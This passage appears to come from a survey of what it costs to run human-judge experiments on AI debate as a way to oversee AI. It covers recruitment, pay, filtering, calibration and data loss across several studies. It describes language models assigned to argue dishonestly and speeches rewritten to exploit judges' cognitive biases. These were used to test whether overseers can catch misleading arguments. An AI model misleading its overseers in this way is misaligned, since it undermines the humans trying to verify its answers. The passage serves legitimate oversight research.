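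Recruitment could have solved the main problem only if the team had hired debaters rather than judges. Students could lie convincingly in the 2023 study because anyone who has read a story can lie about it. Lying convincingly about code takes a programmer, and the team would have had to pay a programmer's wage for every argument. The postmortem does not include this in its list of untried remedies, which are fine-tuning GPT-4, improving the prompts, automating the judge, and using a model that had never learned to avoid misleading people. The team thought industry laboratories might already have such a model. Julian Michael took a similar view of the whole field in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He expected debate to need as much investment as developers already put into training on human feedback, and thought that organisations with plenty of people and computing power were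 best placed to provide it.

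## Thirty contractors at 35 dollars an hour: debates between language models in 2024

Michael and colleagues expected debate protocols to become much faster to test once language models could do the arguing. In November 2023, about three months after that group's last sessions, a team led by Akbir Khan of University College London began a trial that confirmed this. The team hired its judges through Pareto.AI, which later supplied judges for the code debates. It published the results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides.

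### Only one person to schedule

The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judges again never saw the stories. Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, with at most 150 words each, so a judge had no more than 900 words to read. Software highlighted quotations that exactly matched the story in green and all others in yellow, and judges were to trust only the green ones. A consultant could write 300 words a round, which kept the two kinds of transcript the same length.

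The team ran both debate and consultancy in static and interactive versions. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript and chose an answer. For static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant in the judge's place. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds.

Static sessions needed no coordination, because the transcript existed before the judge logged in. In interactive sessions, judges waited 30 to 60 seconds for the next round, whereas judges at New York University had waited for two students to log in and write. The contractors worked through their queues at their own pace. The researchers could also change the debaters between batches of questions. They started their second experiment on 15 November and their third, with a new prompt, the next day. In five weeks they ran seven experiments and collected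 2,362 judgments, compared with 413 in seven months at New York University.

Cheap transcripts also allowed a cleaner comparison. The New York team had added consultancy four months into data collection, but Khan's judges worked on the competing protocols during the same period. The researchers rotated which questions each judge saw under which protocol and generated a new transcript for every session, so that one badly argued debate could not mislead several judges. They also chose the consultant's side at random each time. If every judge had seen an even split of honest and dishonest consultants, a judge who had agreed with the first several could have inferred that the rest were probably lying.

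Some of the work moved from scheduling to prompt writing. Models that developers have trained to be honest tend to concede when told to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's job trivial. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions once caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. To make the arguments more persuasive, the team had the model write 16 drafts of each and kept the one that a second model, which had not seen the story, rated most convincing. A three-round debate therefore took at least 96 drafts. The cost formula leaves out this computing, and another group might have to pay for more of it, since the team thanks OpenAI's and Anthropic's research access programmes for support.

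### From 30 recruits to 21 judges

Pareto.AI recruited 30 people through referrals and its own vetting, looking for fluent English and strong general reasoning. They earned $35 an hour for all their work, including the training and the test, which nine of them failed.

In the first week, each recruit answered 24 questions, six under each of the four protocols, and saw the correct answer after each one. These questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the magazine *Slate*. In the second week, each recruit answered another 24, again six per protocol, but these were hard questions about science fiction stories, and the recruits did not see the correct answers.

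The researchers then scored each recruit on how often they agreed with the consensus, and rated their written explanations high, medium or low. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone with a low rating for explanations. This removed nine of the 30 recruits. The bottom quarter was seven or eight people, so the explanation ratings can have removed only one or two more. To rate the explanations, the team had to read those from about 720 judgments. A group short of staff time could probably get by with reading only the explanations of recruits near the cut-off.

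The team chose not to select judges by their accuracy on the hard questions. A real overseer would have no answer key for such questions, so selecting judges with one would overstate what the method could achieve. The first week used easy questions for the same reason, since a real overseer could train judges on easy problems with known answers and would then have to trust them on hard ones.

This rule still allowed selection by accuracy on the easy questions, but most recruits would probably have done well on those, leaving little to separate them.

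Agreement is a good substitute for accuracy only if most judges are usually right. Most were right in this experiment, which is why the later check on accuracy gave much the same ranking. But if a dishonest debater fooled 20 of 30 recruits, the ten who answered correctly would score lower for disagreeing. Where judges are often fooled, filtering by agreement could remove the best of them, and the researchers would not know without an answer key.

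### Teaching judges to state their confidence

Judges gave a probability for each answer, in steps of five points up to 95%, and could not choose 50%. During training they also saw a quadratic score, which penalises judges by the square of the gap between 100% and the probability they gave the correct answer. Like the New York team's formula, it rewards honesty on average. A judge who is 70% sure and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they claim 95% instead, the expected penalty rises to about 0.27, because the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small gains.

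Many judges wrongly concluded that they should always claim the highest confidence. The mistake is understandable, because a bolder claim would have scored better after any correct answer, and most answers to easy questions are probably correct. The team removed the score from the interface, told the judges to match their confidence to their accuracy, and had them complete a calibration game on the forecasting website Metaculus before the main experiments. The game took one to two hours, paid at the normal rate. The researchers held it after the filtering, so they paid 21 people instead of 30, for a total of $735 to $1,470.

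In the test, judges were somewhat underconfident in debates but better calibrated than in consultancies. The game may have contributed to this, but every judge played it, so there is no untrained group for comparison.

If judges rate their confidence honestly, a team can spend more to get more accurate judgments. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of these were right, compared with 88% of all judgments. A team that kept only these would pay about 50% more for each judgment it kept and would have no answer to the other questions. On a test of only 47 questions, asking several judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy on debates to between 95% and 98% (one wrong answer), at up to six times the cost per question.

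### The 953 test judgments

The test began on 20 December 2023. Each of the 21 judges received 47 questions and had four weeks to answer them. The team collected 953 of the 987 assignments, a loss of about 3%.

Judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment of 480 judgments without transcripts, they were right 60% of the time, so they could guess a little from the wording of the question and answers.

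The ten-point advantage for debate is the same size as in the New York study, and Julian Michael describes it as the same result in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about five points to 15, compared with zero to 21 for the New York data. The true interval is wider, because the 953 judgments come from only 21 people and 47 questions. The advantage was clear in the static sessions (*p* = 0.001) and marginal in the interactive ones (*p* = 0.048).

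Judges were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges' questions to steer the debaters towards what mattered. With roughly 240 judgments in each group, the study could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points either way. Static debate is still the obvious choice for a team with little money, because the two waits of 30 to 60 seconds in an interactive debate cost between 60 cents and $1.20 in wages per session, and judges also need paid time to write their questions.

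The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments, with the relevant parts of the stories, and recorded one or more causes for each. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence, and in 4% the judge had simply clicked the wrong answer. Including cases of bad reasoning or false intuition, judges' mistakes contributed to at most 36% of the errors in debates, so even perfect judges would have raised accuracy by only about four points. Selecting judges more strictly or paying them more would have improved accuracy less than using better debaters.

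In consultancy, by contrast, 74% of errors involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Twelve of the 16 judges who filled in a survey said debates were easier to judge.

Before the test, the average judge had made 48 judgments in training and filtering and about 112 more in the seven earlier experiments. The 12% error rate therefore comes from practised judges who had passed the filtering, and new recruits would probably do worse. The rate was also measured with debaters who could quote from a text, and software could check those quotations. The researchers expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

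*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used a further 519 human judgments to test the claim in its title. Judges read debates in which a weaker model, either Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, argued against a copy of itself, and they were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, 2024) also found that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller and the judges were language models. The evidence from human judges therefore comes mainly from one comparison, in which the questions changed along with the debaters.

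### The pay bill

The team reports "over a thousand hours of annotator time" but no time per judgment. If the thousand hours cover all 6,476 judgments the project collected, each took a little over nine minutes. The table assumes 10 minutes at the low end and 15 at the high end. The lower figures are more likely, because 15 minutes would imply about 1,600 hours, which few people would describe as "over a thousand". All amounts are wages at $35 an hour, before Pareto.AI's charge.

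| Stage | Judgments | Wages at 10 minutes each | Wages at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 30 people | 720 | $4,200 | $6,300 |
| Filtering, 30 people | 720 | $4,200 | $6,300 |
| Calibration game, 21 people (1 or 2 hours) | | $700 | $1,500 |
| Seven preparatory experiments | 2,362 | $13,800 | $20,700 |
| Main test | 953 | $5,600 | $8,300 |
| No-transcript and weaker-debater experiments | 999 | $5,800 | $8,700 |
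| Judgments the paper does not itemise | 722 | $4,200 | $6,300 |
| Total | 6,476 | $38,500 | $58,100 |

In the cost formula, *S* is the screening hours spent on filtering, *T* covers training and the calibration game, *J* is everything else, and *R* is zero. The team does not report Pareto.AI's fee. If it were a third of pay, as Prolific charges universities, the total would be about $51,000 to $78,000.

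Wages in Khan's study average between $6 and $9 per judgment. Although the New York study had a lower hourly rate, it probably paid more per session, between $32 and $64, because it also paid students to read the stories and write most of the arguments. But only 953 of Khan's judgments, one in seven, belong to the main test, and dividing all the wages among those comes to between $40 and $61 per judgment.

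The preparatory experiments were the largest expense. They varied the prompts, the models and the length of the arguments, but judges' accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%. Some addressed real objections. One gave consultants twice as many words per round, to rule out that debate did better only because its transcripts were longer. A team that adopted the finished protocol could skip most of these experiments. Training, filtering, calibration and a test of the same size would cost $14,700 to $22,400 in wages, or $15 to $24 per test judgment, and more than 60% of that would go to preparing the judges.

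A larger budget could have paid for more judges on each question, but not for many more questions. The preparatory experiments and the main test used 191 of the 200 questions that met the team's criteria, 144 in the former and 47 in the latter. The two later experiments list another 56, which takes the total past 200, and the paper does not explain where the extra questions came from. More judges would have reduced the uncertainty from differences between judges, but not the uncertainty from having only 47 questions.

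The estimate also leaves out staff costs. Dan Valentine ran the human experiments and worked on the study's software with two colleagues. The recruits' training and the test took about three months in total. New York University advertised a similar research job at $90,000 a year. At that salary, three months of one person's time costs $22,500, about as much as the wages for the shortened version of the trial.

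## Members of the public on crowd platforms: debate studies of 2025 and 2026

Khan's team spent about three months training and testing judges whom it used repeatedly. A group with less time can instead pay several hundred strangers for a short session each. Four teams did roughly this in 2025 and 2026. All four recruited on Prolific and had language models write the arguments, so they needed people only as judges.

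In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose answers experts had already checked against journal articles, which kept the cost of reference answers low.

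Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research led the confirmation-bias study of July 2025, with co-authors at Princeton, the Georgia Institute of Technology and elsewhere, and funding from Open Philanthropy. In its Prolific experiment, only half of the 192 participants had the equivalent of a single round of debate, reading the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

Carro and colleagues, most of them based in Argentina, tested debate on ten scientific topics that few laypeople know well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an October 2026 paper from Brown University, used detective stories with known culprits. Two models accused different suspects. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon or making them longer.

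### What the four teams paid

| Study | Pay | Time | People recruited | People kept | Judgments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | $16 an hour (assumed) | 11 minutes a session | 650 surveyed | 68 | 896 |
| Recchia and colleagues, Prolific experiment | £18.16 each | 65 minutes | 192, plus replacements | 192 | 768 |
| Carro and colleagues | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour | | about 690 | 507 | 507 |
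| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | $4.50 each, plus $0.50 if right | 15 minutes (expected) | 400 | 369 | 369 |

The $16 in the first row is an assumption, close to what the other teams paid. The £18.16 payment works out to about £16.80 an hour, and the $4.50 payment to $18 an hour for someone who takes the expected time.

Carro and colleagues report average hourly pay for each of their five conditions but not the length of a session. Judges in a consultancy earned £11.48 an hour. Judges who read a debate earned £16.93 if the final question was about the same subject as the debate, and £19.63 if it was about a related one. Those two tasks were almost identical, so the difference in pay is little evidence of how much judges demand. The team changed its payments during the study as it learned how long the tasks took, and gave some people bonuses.

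### One judgment each, or many

In the detective study, each person judged a single debate, so the researchers paid for a whole session to get one verdict. Before the debate, participants filled in a questionnaire, read the instructions, passed a comprehension check and judged a practice case. Afterwards they answered a question about the story and others about the debaters' style.

The total was still small, at between $2,400 and about $2,670. Base pay for 400 people came to $1,800, and Prolific's fee for universities, a third of pay, raises that to $2,400. The higher figure assumes everyone also earned the 50-cent bonus. Each of the 369 usable judgments therefore cost between $6.50 and $7.23, excluding staff time and debate generation.

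Recchia and colleagues got four judgments from each person, but their overhead was larger. The median participant spent 18 minutes on the tutorial, 29 on the questions and 18 on reasoning tests. About £8 of the £18.16 payment went to judging, or £2 a question, and the rest went to the tutorial and tests.

The COVID-19 study spread its overhead over more sessions per judge. Its 68 judges averaged about 13 sessions each, counting both debate and consultancy. An 11-minute session costs $2.93 at $16 an hour, or $3.91 with Prolific's fee.

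Because judges were reused, the 896 sessions from 68 people are less informative than 896 from different people would be. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so that nobody could carry knowledge from one to the next. They had ten questions on each of ten topics, and someone who has just read about Concorde knows the answer to several questions about supersonic aircraft.

With $2,400 of one-off judging, the detective study found that the rewritten speeches shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had planned for five judges on each of the 64 rewritten debates and 20 on each of the four originals. That was enough to detect the combined effect of four rhetorical techniques. The separate estimates for each technique also favoured the side using it, but none was statistically significant.

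The size of the shift probably overstates how much such rhetoric matters in general. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way. This screening saved money on debates that would have moved nobody, but it also meant that the human judges saw only debates that had already changed a model's verdict. All 68 debates also came from four stories, so the interval does not cover how much the effect would vary with other stories.

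### Whether bonuses help

There is only weak evidence that bonuses make crowd participants try harder. Recchia and colleagues told half of their Prolific participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, the bonus had an unusual condition. Participants would earn it only if a language model that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions, and nobody earned it.

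The same team also tried a more direct bonus with the freelancers it hired on Upwork. The first group of 67 received $17.50 a question whether or not they were right, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. The second group of 39 received the same rate per question, plus $20 for reading the instructions and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions. At the accuracy they achieved, the bonus came to about $500 per person on top of base pay of $860. Among freelancers who worked without the model's checklist, both groups were right 74% of the time.

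The two groups also received different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus. People in the second group could also spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did. They probably ran out of ideas for checking a legal or medical answer before they ran out of motivation, which more money would not fix.

The detective study offered everyone the same 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, so it cannot show whether the bonus improved anything. The researchers risked little by including it, because the bonuses could cost at most $200 before fees.

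### Selecting judges by what they already believe

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* looked for judges who had opinions on the question rather than judges who knew nothing about it, because the people who oversee AI systems will have opinions too. The team wanted equal numbers of people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it.

The researchers screened 650 candidates in several stages, including surveys of their beliefs, to find 68 qualified judges, 34 from each camp, or nearly ten candidates per judge. If each survey took five minutes at $16 an hour, 650 surveys would have cost about $870, or $1,160 with the fee. The 896 judging sessions would have cost about $2,630, or $3,500 with the fee. On these assumptions, selecting judges by belief added about a third to the participant bill, or about $1.30 per judgment with the fee.

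The number of surveys needed depends mainly on how rare the view is. A team that needs *n* judges with a view held by a fraction *p* of the pool must survey about *n*/*p* people. Finding 34 such judges takes about 340 surveys if one person in ten holds the view, and about 1,700 if one in 50 does. Repeat sessions make this affordable because the team pays to find each judge only once. A design that used each judge once would have needed nearly ten surveys per judgment.

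The two groups of judges the team paid for responded differently to advice but started with similar knowledge. Before the debates, the judges who accepted the consensus were right about 64% of the claims, and the sceptics about 62%. Believing that vaccines or masks work does not tell someone whether a specific claim about cloth masks is true.

Debate raised both groups by about seven points. After hearing a single consultant, however, the consensus group fell from 63% to 56%, while the sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the consensus group and five for the sceptics, which was not statistically significant. A study that ignored beliefs would have reported only the overall advantage of ten points.

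Carro and colleagues avoided a separate survey by asking about beliefs at the start of the main task. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can fly at the speed of sound. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Because the topics were obscure, the answers split fairly evenly without any selection of participants.

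This general belief roughly predicted people's answers to the specific question. The two matched in 67% of cases, compared with about half if they were unrelated. Participants also answered the specific question before seeing any arguments, and were right 48% of the time. This directly measured what judges know on their own, which the 2022 sandwiching study did only at the end of its work.

Where one belief was more common, the researchers balanced the groups by randomly deleting responses, which can be expensive. If 60 of 100 valid responses come from the grounded group, the team must delete 20 of them to leave 40 in each group. Keeping all 100 and averaging the two groups' accuracies gives the same balance at no extra cost, and the estimate is more precise because it uses more data.

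Some conditions were unbalanced after the deletions. The consultancy results cover 48 grounded and 32 erroneous judges, and the group discussions cover 77 grounded and 50 erroneous judges.

The main finding about human judges is that debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it close to 50%. The improvement under debate is significant, but the comparison between the two methods is much less certain. After the session, debate judges were nine points more accurate than consultancy judges, but with 92 and 80 people in the two groups, a rough 95% interval for that gap runs from −6 to 24 points. The debate judges also started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve.

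### Several judges in one room

Carro and colleagues let judges in two conditions discuss the debate with others before giving a final answer. Groups sometimes reach better decisions than individuals, and researchers who design debate protocols have suggested using juries.

Participants in the human groups first read the debate and answered alone, then entered an online chat room with one to three others. They had to be there at the same time to respond to each other's arguments, which removes the main convenience of a crowd platform, where people can normally start a task whenever they like. Fast readers have to wait for the others, and anyone who leaves spoils the session for the whole room. If each of four people has a 10% chance of not turning up, the full group assembles only about two times in three. These rooms could open with two, three or four people, which reduces the number of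 lost sessions.

The team member who coordinated each room opened the discussion, posted neutral, prewritten prompts to encourage everyone to take part, and closed the room after three to ten minutes. The 127 people in the final data would fill between 32 and 63 rooms, so the conversations took roughly 1.5 to 10.5 hours in total. The coordinator probably spent longer than that waiting for people and starting rooms.

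Participants in these groups earned an average of £17.50 an hour, and the team says that it raised some payments to encourage people to turn up on time. The best comparison is the hybrid condition, in which one person discussed the debate with two language models and earned an average of £10.40. The models' opening arguments were written before the person arrived, so nobody had to coordinate. Pay was therefore 68% higher when participants met other people. Some of this gap may come from errors in estimating how long the tasks would take, since one of the solo debate conditions paid £19.63, more than both the groups and the hybrid condition.

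Discussion also makes the data harder to analyse, because participants influence each other's answers. If one confident participant persuades three others, treating the three changes of mind as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The researchers accounted for the dependence between people in the same room by treating the room as the unit of analysis. They calculated the net change in correct answers in each room, so a room where two people switched to the right answer and one switched to the wrong one scored plus one. Then they randomly flipped the signs of the room scores many times and checked how often chance alone produced a total as large as the real one. This approach reduced the sample from 127 people to a few dozen rooms.

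The discussions did not improve accuracy. After reading the debate, participants in the human groups were right 63% of the time before talking to anyone and 62% afterward. Their average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%, which is a bad result for oversight.

The team also tested voting, without recruiting anyone else. It sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, where all three had read the same debate, and took the majority verdict as the group's decision. These groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Each group decision uses three paid judgments, yet it is barely more accurate than one person in the discussion condition judging alone. Neither form of jury looks worth its cost on this evidence, though 72 groups are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

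### What each team lost, and why

| Cause of loss | Study | Number lost |
|---|---|---|
| Did not qualify after the belief survey | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 582 of 650 (90%) |
| Failed an attention check, hurried, or deleted at random for balance | Carro and colleagues | about 183 of 690 (27%) |
| Failed a question about the story or read too fast | *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | 31 of 400 (8%) |
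| Dropped out of several weeks' work | Recchia and colleagues, first Upwork group | 3 of 70 (4%) |

The COVID-19 team lost by far the largest share of its recruits but probably spent less than $1,200 on them, so the percentages don't show which studies wasted the most money.

That team also lost some judges later. Its 448 debate sessions averaged 8.8 per judge, which implies about 51 judges, and its 448 consultancy sessions averaged 6.6 per judge, which implies all 68. So about a quarter of the qualified judges contributed no debates to the final data, either because they left or because the researchers discarded their sessions.

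Carro and colleagues do not report how many of the 183 excluded responses were valid ones deleted for balance. If their quality checks removed 8%, as the detective study's did, balancing would account for about 130. That seems too many, since they describe the beliefs as reasonably balanced to begin with. Their attention check may have been harder to pass, or the live rooms may have lost more people. If the team paid all 690 participants, each response it kept cost 36% more than the payment for one session. The group sizes in the results add up to 493, 14 fewer than the 507 responses the team reports keeping.

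In their Prolific experiment, Recchia and colleagues instead excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and recruited replacements until they had 192 people. The final sample size therefore doesn't show how many people they had to recruit, and a budget for this kind of study needs a reserve for replacements. The researchers had also promised to pay anyone whom Prolific timed out, as long as that person finished within 24 hours, and handling these cases takes staff time.

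Checks do not catch every bad response. The team read the 72 conversations in which the model's initial answer was wrong but the participant reached the right one, and in four the participant appeared to have chosen the opposite of what they meant. Khan and colleagues found a similar share of such slips among trained judges' wrong verdicts, so stricter recruitment would probably not eliminate them.

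### Platform rules and minimum pay

Prolific recommends a minimum hourly rate. Carro and colleagues describe all five of their average rates as consistent with it, which means the recommended rate was no higher than £10.40 when they recruited. With a flat payment, someone who takes twice as long as the average earns half the average rate, so a team whose average is close to the minimum can expect to pay some people less than the minimum.

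Researchers can also restrict a study to people with a high approval rate, the share of a participant's past submissions that researchers accepted. Carro and colleagues required 95%, Recchia and colleagues 97%, and the detective study 100%. The rate indicates whether someone follows instructions but not what they know, though the four teams mostly wanted people without expertise.

A general pool still contains some experts. Of the 116 Upwork freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, sixteen reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and ten in law, although the questions on those subjects were supposed to be beyond the participants' expertise. Asking about experience takes a few seconds, and a team that asks before the main task can decide whether to keep these people before paying them for hours of work.

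### Ethics review

The University of Buenos Aires ethics committee approved the study by Carro and colleagues, and all participants gave informed consent. Participants were not told who or what the others in their chat room were, and in the hybrid condition both of the others were language models with invented personal characteristics. Researchers who want to hide this should expect to justify it to an ethics committee, and should allow time for the review before recruitment starts.

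The COVID-19 study raises a more serious concern, because its consultants argued for false health claims half the time. Judges who accepted the scientific consensus switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 23% of their consultancy sessions. Teams running such experiments should tell participants the correct answers at the end and pay them for the extra time. The detective study had a smaller risk of upsetting participants, which it reduced by leaving out stories about serious crimes.

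Recchia and colleagues gave participants an information sheet and obtained their explicit consent, but they mention no ethics committee in their account of recruitment. A company or small research group without its own committee has to find an outside reviewer or rely on its own judgment.

### Judges who secretly use AI

When participants paste a debate into a chatbot and submit its verdict, the study records the model's judgment instead of theirs. This is a serious problem for oversight research because Carro and colleagues found that people and models respond differently to debate. Chatbot use is hard to prevent when judges work at home.

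Carro and colleagues told participants not to use chatbots, the internet or books, but their attention check could not enforce this because a chatbot would pass it easily. Their data do allow an indirect test of whether participants used chatbots. Language models with no assigned opinions answered about 80% of the team's questions correctly without a debate, while the human participants answered 48% correctly. If a fifth of the participants had secretly asked a chatbot and the rest had guessed, the human figure would have been about 56%. Widespread cheating on the opening question therefore looks unlikely, unless honest participants did much worse than guessing. Any team can run the same test by including a few questions that most laypeople get wrong but a chatbot gets right.

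Recchia and colleagues told participants in their Prolific experiment to avoid outside sources, and added tests they had chosen because GPT-4 did badly on them. In one, the player pushes blocks around a grid to hide from two medusas while collecting stars. The median participant spent 18 minutes on all the tests that followed the main task, some of which had other purposes, such as measuring numeracy. That time comes to about £5 of each person's £18.16, or roughly £970 across the study.

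A puzzle like this is useful only for a short time, since a task that GPT-4 could not do may be easy for a model released two years later. Solving it unaided shows that a participant is a person, but the puzzle comes too late to show whether they used a chatbot for the questions that count.

For the Upwork experiment, the team banned generative AI and had freelancers record their screens while they researched each question. Recording probably discourages cheating, but the recordings take a long time to check. With 106 people and 48 questions of about 20 minutes each, the study produced up to 1,700 hours of video, more than most groups could watch. The team built software to turn the recordings into text, mainly to train a model on them, but its first version correctly captured less than a third of what happened on screen. The recordings also don't show who is at the keyboard. The team allowed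 substitutes, and at least one freelancer handed the work to someone else.

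## Trained specialists in university and non-profit studies

Published debate studies with domain experts as judges are rare. Searches for trials from 2025 and 2026 in medicine, law and software found none, and neither did a more cursory search in mathematics, though some may exist. Researchers have good reason to avoid such judges, because the experiment needs debaters who know more than the judge. If specialists had judged the questions that Carro and colleagues put to laypeople, nearly all of them would have answered correctly before the debate, which could then have done little except mislead them.

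An experiment with specialist judges needs questions that specialists often get wrong, and these are expensive to write and check. Results from laypeople may not carry over to real use, because a hospital or a law firm would probably ask its own professionals to check an AI system's work, and they may respond to arguments differently from the public.

The best evidence on what specialists cost and how they behave as participants comes from research with aims other than AI oversight. In these studies, specialists checked exam answers, carried out research projects and fixed software for pay. The researchers had to find, pay and keep the same kinds of people that a debate study would need, though in most of the studies nobody tried to mislead the specialist.

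### Doctors and lawyers who check an AI system's work

Recchia and colleagues came close to using experts as judges when they built the medical questions in their *FindTheFlaws* datasets. They chose 319 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians answered each question and evaluated the model's long explanation, which they could read while answering. They could also search the internet. At first the team did not tell them that it had picked questions that were difficult for the model.

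The same medical resident served as one of the two clinicians throughout. On the first 149 questions, the resident agreed with the model 69% of the time and with the answer key 46% of the time. If the model got a fifth of those questions right, as it did over the whole set, the resident accepted at least six in ten of its wrong answers. The team then told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. On the remaining 170, the resident's agreement with the model fell to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose to 58%. Both changes are statistically significant.

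The nine doctors who took turns as the second clinician agreed with the model 54% of the time both before and after the warning, so the resident's improvement is weak evidence that warnings help. Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the answer key, or may reflect differences between American practice, on which the questions are based, and British practice, in which most of the doctors had trained. Still, no clinician matched the key on more than 59% of the questions, so there are evidently medical questions hard enough for an experiment with expert judges.

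Doctors can also find it hard to tell whether a doctor or an AI wrote the reasoning they are reading. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internal medicine physicians read 62 differential diagnoses, which are reasoned lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. An AI system called CaBot wrote half of them, and doctors discussing the same 31 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote the rest. The physicians identified the source correctly 16 times, when guessing would have given about 31 correct answers. They also rated CaBot's texts higher for quality, justification and citations. Five doctors were enough to establish a difference this large, but they would be too few to compare two oversight methods whose results differ by ten percentage points.

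*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) simulated court work with a design much closer to an oversight experiment, but its participants were beginners. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a claim, and someone has to check that the claim meets each legal requirement. Each participant reviewed 12 cases. One group saw an AI system's recommendations and citations, and the other worked without them in a separate room. Court staff usually take about four minutes per case, but the researchers allowed ten, based on the times in a pilot study.

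Each participant received a $100 gift card and a free dinner. The 12 cases could take up to two hours, so the gift card paid at least $50 per hour of reviewing, or $8.33 a case, not counting the time spent on training. The software marked any requirement that a participant had not reached by the deadline as satisfied. Slow readers would therefore have been recorded as approving claims they had not checked, which could make the unaided group look more careless than it was.

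*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) offered four practising attorneys a similar sum, $100 each, to review ten chatbot conversations about legal problems. Each attorney had to read two court cases, the prompts based on them and a scoring guide, then answer three open questions about each conversation. This could easily take three hours, which would make the payment about $33 an hour. The attorneys also saw the researchers' labels beside each conversation. This saves time but may incline attorneys to accept the labels, so the reviews are a check on the researchers' labels rather than an independent judgment.

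### What a reference answer costs

A study with lay judges still needs specialists if nobody has yet produced reliable answers to its questions. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. An expert wrote each question and an explanation of its answer, and other experts checked it. Recchia and colleagues then hired 20 more specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, to work on 198 of the questions. At least three specialists therefore worked on each answer.

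The new specialists checked step-by-step solutions that a language model had drafted from the original explanations, and revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 that the team kept. They also changed 165 of the model's 198 drafts of flawed solutions, which were meant to convince a non-expert with internet access and could serve as the dishonest side in a later debate. Even after the earlier checks, the new specialists disagreed with the original question writers often enough that the team marked seven questions as unreliable.

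The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. If the average was similar, the 638 answers took about 310 hours. At $50 an hour, the rate that three annotators with biomedical training earned in *MedFabric* (2026), a study of fabricated details in medical text, the work would have cost about $15,400, or $48 a question.

Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The remaining 222 would have cost $69 each. Excluding such questions makes sense when the aim is a trustworthy answer, but it also removes the questions that clinicians find hardest, which an experiment with expert judges would most need.

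Each legal expert in *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of questions on Korean law, earned 100,000 won (about $75) for revising 20 items and evaluating another 60. The researchers estimated that this would take two and a half hours, or less than two minutes per item, so the experts earned about 94 cents for each one. GPT-4o had already written the questions and answers, so the experts were correcting drafts, but two minutes is still very little time to check an answer that combines several legal provisions. The budget for reference answers depends much more on the minutes allowed per answer than on the hourly rate.

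The cost also depends on how many specialists answer each question. For one dataset, Recchia and colleagues had language models argue for both answers to ten questions on contract and evidence law, and hired six American attorneys to review the arguments sentence by sentence. Three attorneys read each argument. In about a fifth of the 522 sentences, exactly one of the three found a serious problem. Two doctors reviewed similar arguments about surgery and also disagreed on about a fifth of the sentences. With only one reviewer per argument, the researchers would not have seen these disagreements and would have treated contested claims as settled.

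Scientists disagree more about whether a criticism of a paper is important than about whether it is correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated individual criticisms of published papers, some by human reviewers and some by AI systems. Where two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct. Much of that agreement could be chance, because they considered most criticisms correct. Two people who each marked 89% of them correct at random would agree about 80% of the time. The scientists agreed only 60% of the time on whether a criticism was significant, marginally significant or insignificant. Nobody had trained them or discussed practice cases with them beforehand, though doing so might have brought their standards closer together.

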